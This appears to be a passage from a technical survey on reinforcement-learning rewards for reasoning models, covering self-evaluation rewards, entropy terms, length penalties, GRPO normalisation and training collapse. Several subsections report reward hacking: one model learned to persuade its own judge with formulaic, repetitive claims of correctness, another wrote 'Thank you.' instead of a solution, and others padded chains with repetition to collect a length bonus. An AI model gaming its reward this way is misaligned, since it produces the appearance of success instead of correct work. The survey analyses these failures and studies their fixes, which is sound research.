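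### When the model judges its own answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base the problem, its own solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" after each response. The reward was the model's log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run trained with true answers across six trials. Such a fast rise suggests that the model could already solve most of the problems and mainly learned to finish them properly.

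With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to persuade its judge. Its solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and included lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the trained model found phrases that most of them accepted.

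A few true answers did prevent it. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random share of the questions. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of questions and declined only slightly at 1%. PURE needed the same 10% to stop its model from writing "Thank you." instead of a solution.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's assessments of correctness, but the size of the rewards may matter more. Without the true answer, a judge might give "Yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 for two responses, a difference of 0.10 in log-probability. With it, the judge might give 0.99 for the right response and 0.001 for the wrong one, a difference of 6.9. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a question with a known answer can move the model about 70 times as far as one without. With a reward that stayed between 0 and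 1, or with ordinary GRPO normalisation, more than 1% of the questions might therefore need known answers.

### Can a model be rewarded for both more and less entropy?

An entropy bonus and a reward for falling entropy can work together because they act at different places and times. The bonus acts on the distribution at each token and keeps alternatives available from one update to the next. The reward for falling entropy compares the later parts of a finished chain with its beginning. A model can do well on both if it considers several approaches at the start and is certain of its arithmetic by the end. A bonus for entropy everywhere does conflict with a reward like PEAR's for low entropy throughout the chain.

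Xiong and colleagues tested these extremes on the 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding high average entropy lowered accuracy on AMC23 from 80.0% to 10.0% and made responses run almost to the token limit. Rewarding low average entropy left accuracy on AMC23 and AIME 2024 unchanged but cut responses by more than half. Rewarding falling entropy raised accuracy to 87.5% on AMC23 and from 43.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2024. This comparison favours rewarding falling entropy over rewarding a high or low average, but it provides little evidence about the milder methods in the previous section, which don't reward entropy across the whole chain.

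The two kinds of signal can be combined. ETR's training settings include a small entropy coefficient, which normally rewards uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues added their rewards to DAPO, whose looser clipping keeps entropy up. Average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 63.1% to 66.3%, with a quarter fewer tokens. But if the cap made the bonus for drops nearly constant, this run mainly tested the brevity reward.

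The right balance probably also depends on the starting model. Yu, Mou and colleagues report that the success of training on internal signals depends on the model's initial entropy. A model that is uncertain even where it can answer correctly can gain from becoming more certain, but if a model is already certain, the training mostly reduces the variety of its answers. The main results in the papers on ETR, InfoDensity and ERR+ wouldn't show this loss, because they measure accuracy with a single answer per question. In the earlier GTPO comparison, the loss became clear only with 64 attempts.

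## Bonuses and penalties on chain length

Rewards for falling entropy shorten reasoning chains as a side effect. Developers can also include length in the reward directly, usually as a penalty but sometimes as a bonus. This became common in early 2025 because chains grew during training on final answers, and some of the extra text did not improve accuracy.

### Why chains grow when only the answer counts

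Part of the growth is useful. A model that checks a result or tries a second approach gets more answers right, so the outcome reward reinforces the longer text. However, the way the training program averages also causes some of the growth.

The original GRPO averages the update over each response's tokens before averaging over responses. If response $i$ has advantage $A_i$ and $L_i$ tokens, GRPO multiplies each token's update by $A_i/L_i$. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets −0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens and −0.000145 if it has 4,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours longer responses when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are right.

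Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more tokens to add up, so the division by length needn't matter. They are right about the size of the loss, but the model learns from the gradient. The gradients of the token log-probabilities add up to the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. Dividing that sum by $L_i$ is the same as replacing the response's advantage with $A_i/L_i$, which among wrong responses is least negative for the longest.

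*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) predicts that GRPO will shorten responses if it trains only on correct ones and lengthen them if it trains only on incorrect ones. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses did write longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

The division also affects text that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a group has two right responses of 2,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 8,000, and all four open with the same sentence. Each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so without the division the changes to that sentence cancel. With it, the right responses count four times as much as the wrong ones, and the sentence becomes more probable even though it didn't affect the outcome. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, by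 Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, identifies this kind of bias on shared openings as a general property of GRPO-style methods with uneven weights.

### The Dr. GRPO correction

Liu, Chen and colleagues call their corrected method Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It multiplies each token's change by

$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{C} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{A_i}{L_i},$$

where $C$ is the same constant for every response, such as the maximum length. The standard deviation disappears too, because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that are almost always right or almost always wrong. This second change has a price on hard questions. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a question with one correct response in eight moves a GRPO-trained model 66% as far as an evenly split one. Without the standard deviation, it is 44%.

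Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses lengthened under both methods while the reward was rising, so GRPO's division by response length can't explain all of the growth. After the reward's rise slowed, responses kept lengthening only under GRPO. On five benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. The researchers also found the same division in five open-source PPO programs, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) still recommends the Dr. GRPO correction for runs in which length gradually increases but accuracy doesn't.

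*DAPO* (2025) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token in the group counts equally. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, but made length grow more steadily. With either correction, a response four times as long has about four times the influence on the update. It may be impossible for a method to be both unbiased and indifferent to length. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper by Ding and colleagues on this impossibility.

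Fatemi and colleagues argue that responses grow longer because of unsolved problems. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response got a reward of −0.5, and the loss fell as responses grew. But their formula for the loss contains the reward divided by the length. With a constant negative reward, the loss falls whenever responses get longer, so this result can't show why they grew. In their other, more useful experiment, they trained on three sets of AIME problems that the model solved 16% to 38% of the time, and responses became shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO. A training set full of problems that the model can't solve may therefore lengthen chains that a more suitable set would shorten.

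### The main length terms

The mildest rule leaves most responses alone. DAPO gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adds

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480\\[6pt] -1 & L > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

The soft penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a response of 18,432 tokens. A right answer at the hard limit still earns 0, more than any wrong one. The usual alternative, failing every response that hits the limit, penalises sound reasoning for being too long. When changes to GRPO were added one at a time on a 32-billion-parameter model, leaving responses that hit the limit out of the update raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Looser clipping then raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty to 41%. The measured gain from each change may depend on the order in which they were added.

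Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each response with the others in its group:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}.$$

Here $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right response gets $\lambda_i$ on top of its outcome reward, and a wrong one gets $\lambda_i$ only if $\lambda_i$ is negative. The bonus falls linearly with length rather than by rank, so lengths of 2,000, 2,100 and 10,000 earn 0.5, 0.49 and −0.5. It also depends only on relative length within the group. Lengths of 500 and 520 earn the same ±0.5 as lengths of 2,000 and 10,000, so the pressure to shorten doesn't ease as responses get shorter. The Kimi team left the penalty out at the start of training, when it could slow learning.

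Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reward brevity only in right answers:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right) & \text{if right}\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the correct responses to the same question. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 at the average length. With $\alpha$ below 1, even an extremely long correct response earns a higher reward than any incorrect one.

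In L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), the length is the user's choice. As *Stop Overthinking* (2025) describes, L1 adds an instruction such as "Think for N tokens" to each training question. Arora and Zanette found that models distilled from R1 can't follow such instructions without training. In its basic form the L1 reward is

$$r = R - \alpha\,|L - L^*|,$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward and $L^*$ the requested length. The reward has to weigh two aims, and a wrong answer can win. At a price of 0.0003 per token, a right answer that misses the target by 3,500 tokens scores −0.05, while a wrong answer of exactly the requested length scores 0.

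The cosine reward pulls right and wrong answers in opposite directions. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted a model to be brief when it succeeds and to keep thinking when it would otherwise fail. Their reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ at length zero to $r_L$ at the limit:

$$r = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\text{limit}}}\right).$$

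The reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1 as the response gets longer. The reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0 with length, but a response that hits the length limit gets −10. The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two end values, but the text makes the direction clear.

These settings make a short answer risky. A very short response that is right with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $2p - 10(1-p)$, while one that stops just before the limit with the same chance of success gets $p$. The short response has the higher average reward only if $p$ exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

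### Four responses under three rules

Suppose a group has four responses, one right and one wrong at each of two lengths, 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. The table gives each response's reward under each rule, followed by the advantage GRPO would compute from it. The figures use the Kimi bonus at full weight, Arora and Zanette's $\alpha$ at 0.4 (the highest value they tried), and the cosine reward's original limit of 14,336 tokens.

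| Response | Outcome only | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 1 (+1.00) | 1.50 (+1.52) | 0.89 (+1.21) | 1.95 (+0.90) |
| Long, right | 1 (+1.00) | 0.50 (+0.17) | 0.71 (+0.76) | 1.21 (+0.73) |
| Short, wrong | 0 (−1.00) | 0.00 (−0.51) | 0.00 (−0.99) | −9.53 (−1.63) |
| Long, wrong | 0 (−1.00) | −0.50 (−1.18) | 0.00 (−0.99) | −2.09 (0.00) |

All three rules rank the short correct response first and the long correct response second, but they differ on the wrong responses. The Kimi rule ranks the long wrong response last, the cosine reward ranks the short one last, and Arora and Zanette's rule ranks the two equally.

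The advantages differ more than the rankings. The Kimi rule gives the long correct response only +0.17, so the model learns little from a success that may have needed all 10,000 tokens. The cosine reward does not penalize the long wrong response.

If the group contained only the two wrong responses, the cosine reward would give the long one an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. The Kimi rule would do the reverse, which can lead to collapse. Arora and Zanette's rule would give no signal.

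### Repeating text to collect the bonus

On a question that the model can't solve, the cosine reward offers up to 10 points for length and nothing for better reasoning that still ends in a wrong answer. Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward. At first, it kept length and accuracy steadier than a plain outcome reward did. With more training, the model began to lengthen its chains on hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which the researchers counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became rarer. The incentive to lengthen chains was strongest when accuracy was low.

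To fix this, Yeo, Tong and colleagues penalized repetition. They gave a reward of −0.05 to each token in any 40-token run that had already appeared in the response, so 200 repeated tokens subtract 10 points, as much as the whole length bonus. Penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than penalizing the response as a whole. They also gave the penalty its own discount factor, which a later section covers. Chains became shorter and test scores rose.

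With both terms, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model improved from 47.3% to 49.7% on average over four benchmarks, while training from the same starting point with a plain outcome reward collapsed. But a check for exact repeats won't catch padding that is reworded each time, and PURE's model also produced repetition that its detector missed.

Rewarding length in right answers was worse. When the reward for a right answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, chains grew very quickly and the model more often failed to finish within the length limit.

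Other rules contain a less obvious length bonus. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a learned reward model for open-ended questions, and their model got higher rewards by writing longer answers without longer reasoning. They therefore penalised the length of the answer *minus* the length of the chain, starting at a difference of 512 tokens. A model can avoid this penalty by reasoning more, as they intended, or by padding its chain. Neither avoids a separate penalty on answers of more than 1,024 tokens.

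In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read charts, giving it 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for a response within a fixed range of lengths. Counting only these two rewards, a wrong answer within the range scores the same as a right answer outside it.

A reward can also favour shorter or longer responses unintentionally. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a continuous score as the reward. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. Training on the uncorrected score made responses shorter. Across four strengths of correction for this bias, from weakest to strongest, response length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%.

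### Do shorter chains cost accuracy?

Fatemi and colleagues argue that brevity and accuracy are correlated. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, correct answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 3,518 tokens and wrong answers averaged 11,519. But hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this gap doesn't show that shortening a given chain would help.

Their training results are better evidence. They gave two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a second round of PPO on just eight maths problems, with no length term in the reward, and picked checkpoints that were short but still reasonably accurate:

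| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2%, 4,842 | 81.0%, 1,965 | 92.9%, 3,718 | 90.3%, 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5%, 12,104 | 30.0%, 6,752 | 53.3%, 10,510 | 51.7%, 6,632 |
| AMC23 | 70.6%, 7,847 | 69.4%, 2,936 | 89.4%, 5,674 | 88.1%, 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6%, 2,597 | 53.1%, 821 | 50.7%, 1,093 | 58.1%, 701 |

Both models lost 1.2 to 3.2 points of accuracy on each of the three maths tests. Their average accuracy still rose slightly, which is the basis for the claim that accuracy was preserved, but all of the gain comes from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That gain may have little to do with shorter chains. The training also penalised answers outside a box, so the models may just have learned to state their answers properly. Still, two points is a small loss given that the chains became about half as long.

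The accuracy lost by shortening chains depends on the difficulty of the questions. Arora and Zanette trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with their brevity reward. On grade-school problems (GSM8K), the model used up to 65% fewer tokens and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. On MATH-500 it used up to 37% fewer tokens and lost 2.2 points, and on AIME 2024 it used only 16% fewer and lost 3.3 points.

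The Kimi team's results show the same pattern in a much stronger model. The long-chain version of Kimi k1.5 scored 96.2% on MATH-500 and 77.5% on AIME. Their short-chain models scored 94.6% and 60.8%, a drop of under 2 points on MATH-500 and about 17 points on AIME, the harder test.

These scores come from early 2025 and are outdated, but the relation between difficulty and lost accuracy probably still holds. The plain length penalty in the L2T comparison also reduced accuracy. SHAPE avoided that loss, but it combined its length penalty with a measure of progress.

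Arora and Zanette prove that the model that maximises their reward is both fully accurate and as brief as possible. The proof assumes that the model can reliably answer every question correctly, so it never has to trade accuracy for brevity. A real model often has to choose between a short method and a more reliable long one. Suppose the short method is right 75% of the time and the long one 90%. With the rewards from the earlier table, their average rewards are 0.67 and 0.64, so training favours the short method.

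A larger context window doesn't always help. Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained the same model with windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the 8,000-token window did best. They suggest that a model needs more training before it can use a larger window well.

### Penalties that adapt to difficulty

If easy questions can be answered with fewer tokens and hard ones can't, the penalty per token should depend on the question. Arora and Zanette's formula partly does this. It compares each response's length only with those of other correct responses to the same question, so responses to hard questions aren't penalised just because those questions need long chains.

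*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) goes further and scales the penalty by how often the model solves the question. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r_i = R_i - \beta\,p\,L_i,$$

where $p$ is the share of the group's responses that are right. A token then costs seven times as much on a question that the model solves seven times in eight as on one that it solves once. If the penalty makes chains so short that the model starts to fail, $p$ falls and the price falls with it. The weakness is that a high $p$ doesn't mean that the question needs few tokens. A model may solve a long calculation every time *because* it writes out every line, and this rule charges the highest price there.

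The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two related methods. Su and Cardie adjust the penalty's coefficient during training according to the model's accuracy. Another method rewards responses for leaving available length unused, but only when every response to the question is correct. *LACONIC* (2026) treats length as a constraint. In the usual form of constrained training, the weight of the length penalty rises while the average response exceeds a length budget and falls once the average is under it.

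GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which cancels the length penalty's coefficient when every response in the group is right. An adaptive coefficient therefore works as intended only in groups with both right and wrong responses, unless training omits this division, as in Dr. GRPO and in Arora and Zanette's training.

Developers report using similar controls. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a length term that applies only to right answers, with a coefficient that adapts during training so that the penalty doesn't fade too quickly. The report credits this term with a significant cut in average length. BlueLM's developers also multiply the answer reward by a repetition factor. If wrong answers earn zero, this factor can't penalise repetition in them, which is where the cosine reward produced repetition. Cognition's September 2026 announcement of its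 SWE-2 model included a section on a "Length-Weighted Reward Baseline", which suggests that length now also enters the baseline used to compute advantages.

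## Why length penalties can make training collapse

A length penalty often shortens chains at first with little change in accuracy, but then accuracy drops sharply and doesn't recover. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B with Arora and Zanette's reward, which favours brevity only among correct answers. Accuracy stayed steady for about 40 steps. A checkpoint from before the collapse averaged 81.9% on five tests, the same as the original model, while using about 55% as many tokens. After more training, the model averaged 68.5% and used only 10% as many tokens as the original.

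The damage hardly showed on easy tests. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.6%, although responses had shrunk from 2,370 tokens to 250. On the harder AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1%.

Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising once reasoning chains get too short. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length across several models and methods of length control. It is harder to explain why training keeps shortening chains past that peak, since the reward that Dai and colleagues used always gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one.

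Training can also collapse without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO with no length term drove responses almost to zero length.

### How normalisation magnifies small differences

When every response in a group is wrong, the outcome rewards are equal and only the length term distinguishes the responses. If each token costs $\beta$, a response of $L_i$ tokens gets the reward $-\beta L_i$, and its GRPO advantage is

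$$A_i = \frac{-\beta L_i + \beta\,\text{mean}(L)}{\beta\,\text{std}(L)} = \frac{\text{mean}(L) - L_i}{\text{std}(L)}.$$

The price $\beta$ cancels, so a weak penalty pushes as hard as a strong one.

Suppose a group has two wrong responses, of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, and the only reward is a penalty of 0.0001 per token. The rewards are −0.1000 and −0.1001, with a mean of −0.10005. Each reward is 0.00005 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.00005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one response were right and the other wrong.

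The small constant $\epsilon$ that many programs add to the denominator limits this effect. If $d$ is half the difference between the two rewards, the advantages become $\pm d/(d+\epsilon)$:

| Price per token | Lengths | $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 and 1,001 | ±1.00 | ±0.98 | ±0.33 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 and 1,001 | ±0.98 | ±0.33 | ±0.005 |
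| 0.000001 | 1,000 and 2,000 | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | ±0.83 |

A large enough constant suppresses the effect of a one-token difference in length when the penalty is weak. But real responses often differ by hundreds or thousands of tokens, and with differences that large, even a very weak penalty acts at nearly full strength.

*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for groups in which every response is right. In a mixed group, the gap between right and wrong answers usually keeps the standard deviation at 0.4 or 0.5. The one-token difference in the first row then changes the advantage by only about 0.0002, so the length penalty keeps its intended weight.

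Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a question's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. With a length penalty, the division also magnifies a consistent push toward shorter responses.

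If the penalty applies to wrong answers, it can create a feedback loop. Shorter chains cause more failures, which produce more groups with only wrong answers, and training on those groups pushes the model towards still shorter chains.

### A test with eleven rewards

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (June 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues tested whether penalising wrong answers for length causes the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each of 11 rewards for 1,200 steps, using 16 responses per question. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reasoning chain fell below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

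In the main comparison, every right answer earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and only $\beta$, the weight of the length term for wrong answers, varied. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens in the chain and final answer combined. The untrained model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Step | $\beta = 0$, first run | $\beta = 0$, second run | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.10$ |
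|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
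| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, even when the term's weight was one-thirtieth of the bonus for right answers. Across all of Lee and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in one of the six cases without it. They conclude that this term is the main cause of collapse.

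### Problems with the explanation

Lee and colleagues consider two wrong responses in their proof. They correctly state that the advantages are always +1 and −1, but then claim that the advantages grow to infinity as the lengths converge. The second claim is wrong because they let the standard deviation shrink to zero while holding the difference in length fixed. With two responses, the standard deviation is half the difference, so both shrink together and their ratio doesn't change. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, whatever the rewards. Normalisation therefore keeps the pressure to shorten from fading, but it can't produce the "explosive" updates they describe.

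As a warning sign, they also report that more than half the groups in collapsing runs had no variation in reward about 200 steps before accuracy fell. These are silent groups, so they can't have produced the explosive updates either.

A more serious problem is the sign of the penalty. The analysis assumes that a wrong response gets $-\beta L$, which favours short ones. But the paper's tables of reward formulas give it

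$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{L}{8192}\right),$$

which is $-\beta$ for an empty response and zero at the length limit. This favours *longer* wrong answers. If the code follows the tables, the runs tested the opposite of the proposed cause. The results fit the tabulated sign better. At steps 400 and 600, chains were longer the larger $\beta$ was, and the run with the largest $\beta$ collapsed last. With one run per weight, though, this could be chance.

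The published methods in the comparison have a similar problem. According to the tabulated formulas, GRPO-LEAD (unrelated to *LEAD*) gives every wrong answer a flat −1, and ReCut favours longer wrong answers. Only a uniform penalty, which subtracts $0.3L/8192$ from every response, matches the analysis, and it did collapse, from 86.8% at step 400 to 68.0% at step 1,200.

The two runs with $\beta = 0$ are the best evidence against the explanation. One collapsed without any length term on wrong answers, and until step 800 it was almost indistinguishable from the run with $\beta = 0.01$. The other counts as stable by the definition, but by step 1,200 its accuracy had fallen from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench. It may simply have been deteriorating more slowly than the first.

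All the collapsed runs gave higher rewards to shorter *right* answers. A run with only the outcome reward still scored 88.8% on MATH-500 at step 1,000. These results suggest that a fixed, continuous reward for brevity among right answers can be enough to cause collapse under GRPO. The experiments don't show whether a penalty on wrong answers makes collapse more likely.

Groups that contain only right answers can explain this. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 are all right, and in those groups length alone determines the advantages. All-wrong groups are rarer even on fairly hard questions, making up only 3% of groups when the model solves a question 20% of the time. The model uses the same weights for every question, so learning to be brief on easy questions also shortens its chains on hard ones. If it then fails every attempt at a hard question, a reward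 that ignores the length of wrong answers gives no signal to lengthen them again. Lee and colleagues describe this second route to collapse, but they treat it as an occasional result of unlucky initialisation.

Other experiments confirm that limiting the penalty to right answers isn't enough to protect accuracy. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), like Dai and colleagues, tested Arora and Zanette's reward. In *Shorten After You're Right*, they used it from the start of training in four settings, and average accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points in each. Their experiments also provide better evidence that penalising long wrong answers does extra harm. With the Kimi k1.5 penalty, which also covers those answers, responses to logic puzzles soon became very short and accuracy fluctuated. A version limited to right answers avoided the worst of these problems.

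Even the Kimi penalty doesn't always cause a collapse. *Step-GRPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it on Qwen3-1.7B, the model that Lee and colleagues trained. Average accuracy over six tests was 60.7%, down from 61.2% before training, and responses were over 40% shorter. But plain GRPO reached 66.1%, so the penalty eliminated all of GRPO's gain.

### ACOER: a bonus that adapts

Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, short for adaptive correct-only efficiency reward. A wrong answer gets no length term, and a right answer of length $L$ earns

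$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{\log\big(1 + 5(1 - L/B)\big)}{\log 6}.$$

The budget $B$ is 85% of the running average chain length for right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. A right answer whose chain length equals the budget earns no bonus, and one at half the budget earns $0.70\alpha$. Because the budget shrinks along with the chains, a model can't keep increasing its bonus just by shortening its chains overall.

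The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time when a moving average of accuracy has dropped by at least two points over 100 steps.

As printed, the formula is undefined for any chain more than about 2% longer than the average correct one, because the logarithm's argument is not positive. The code presumably caps the length term there. If so, all chains past that point get the same length term, which would itself reduce the pressure to shorten them.

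Lowering $\alpha$ is less of a safeguard than it looks, because it has no effect in all-right groups, where the pressure is strongest.

The results are good all the same:

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 4,091 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 78.1%, 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 36.7%, 8,922 |
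| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 | 56.2%, 7,982 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

ACOER removed 33% to 62% of the tokens with little change in accuracy, although accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Lee and colleagues say ACOER's gains over the outcome reward alone aren't statistically significant. The table includes only one ACOER run, on one small model. One of the two runs with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse by their definition, so the single ACOER run is weak evidence that ACOER prevents collapse.

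### Changing the normalisation

A more direct remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) divides by the standard deviation or by 1, whichever is larger. The two wrong responses of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens then get advantages of ±0.00005 instead of ±1.

Batch-level normalisation has much the same effect. The program still subtracts the group's mean reward, but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which contains many questions. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the same two responses get advantages of ±0.000125.

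*GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each kind of reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises over the batch. This restores the effect of the length term's weight, so halving the weight halves the term's contribution to the sum. But a one-token difference in length still becomes ±1 before weighting. *GDPO* reports that the method removed a training collapse seen with GRPO on maths. In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, it did not clearly improve on GRPO with a length reward. GDPO scored 45.5% and GRPO 48.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 59.8% and 59.3% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Both methods scored below the untrained models, which reached 51.9% and 68.2%.

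The length reward wasn't the only cause of those losses. When Wei and colleagues gave length no weight, the smaller model did even worse under GRPO, at 44.6%. Every run limited training responses to 4,000 tokens, while the untrained model averaged 9,213 tokens in the tests. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that a short training limit can shorten responses by itself, which makes it hard to tell what a length reward contributed.

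### Thresholds and truncation

A threshold penalty lowers the reward only for responses beyond a set length. Lee and colleagues found such penalties stable. They are safer because once all the right answers to a question are within the limit, they get the same reward, and training no longer favours shorter ones. Lee and colleagues argue instead that the penalties are stable because their slope is zero almost everywhere, but GRPO never uses the slope of the reward. If 15 right answers are within the limit and one is over it, the long one still gets an advantage of −3.9.

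Truncation, the simplest threshold, cuts off a response at the limit and gives it a reward of zero. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a 4,000-token limit to train models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with ordinary GRPO, but with batch-level normalisation it started to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length. Truncation gives only rewards of 0 and 1, so this gain can't come from suppressing tiny length differences, and probably comes from weighting questions differently according to their difficulty.

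The full DLER recipe also loosens the upper clipping limit and discards groups of responses that provide no training signal. Without the looser limit, policy entropy collapsed. Many of the tokens that the ordinary limit held back were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

Silent groups were common. At the start, nearly half the questions had no rewarded response, mostly because all 16 attempts were too long. Later, about 40% had only rewarded responses. When the program kept these groups, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When it discarded them, responses shrank, then grew again until they used the available length.

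The full recipe raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks while cutting length by 69% to 77%:

| Model | Before training | DLER |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.7%, 10,499 | 56.7%, 2,466 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0%, 7,747 | 69.7%, 2,405 |

When Liu and colleagues replaced truncation with more elaborate penalties but kept the rest of the recipe, only the trade-off between accuracy and length changed. They conclude that the optimisation method matters more than the shape of the penalty. But not every model kept its accuracy under truncation. A stronger 8-billion-parameter model's responses became 55% shorter, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the limited quality of public training data.

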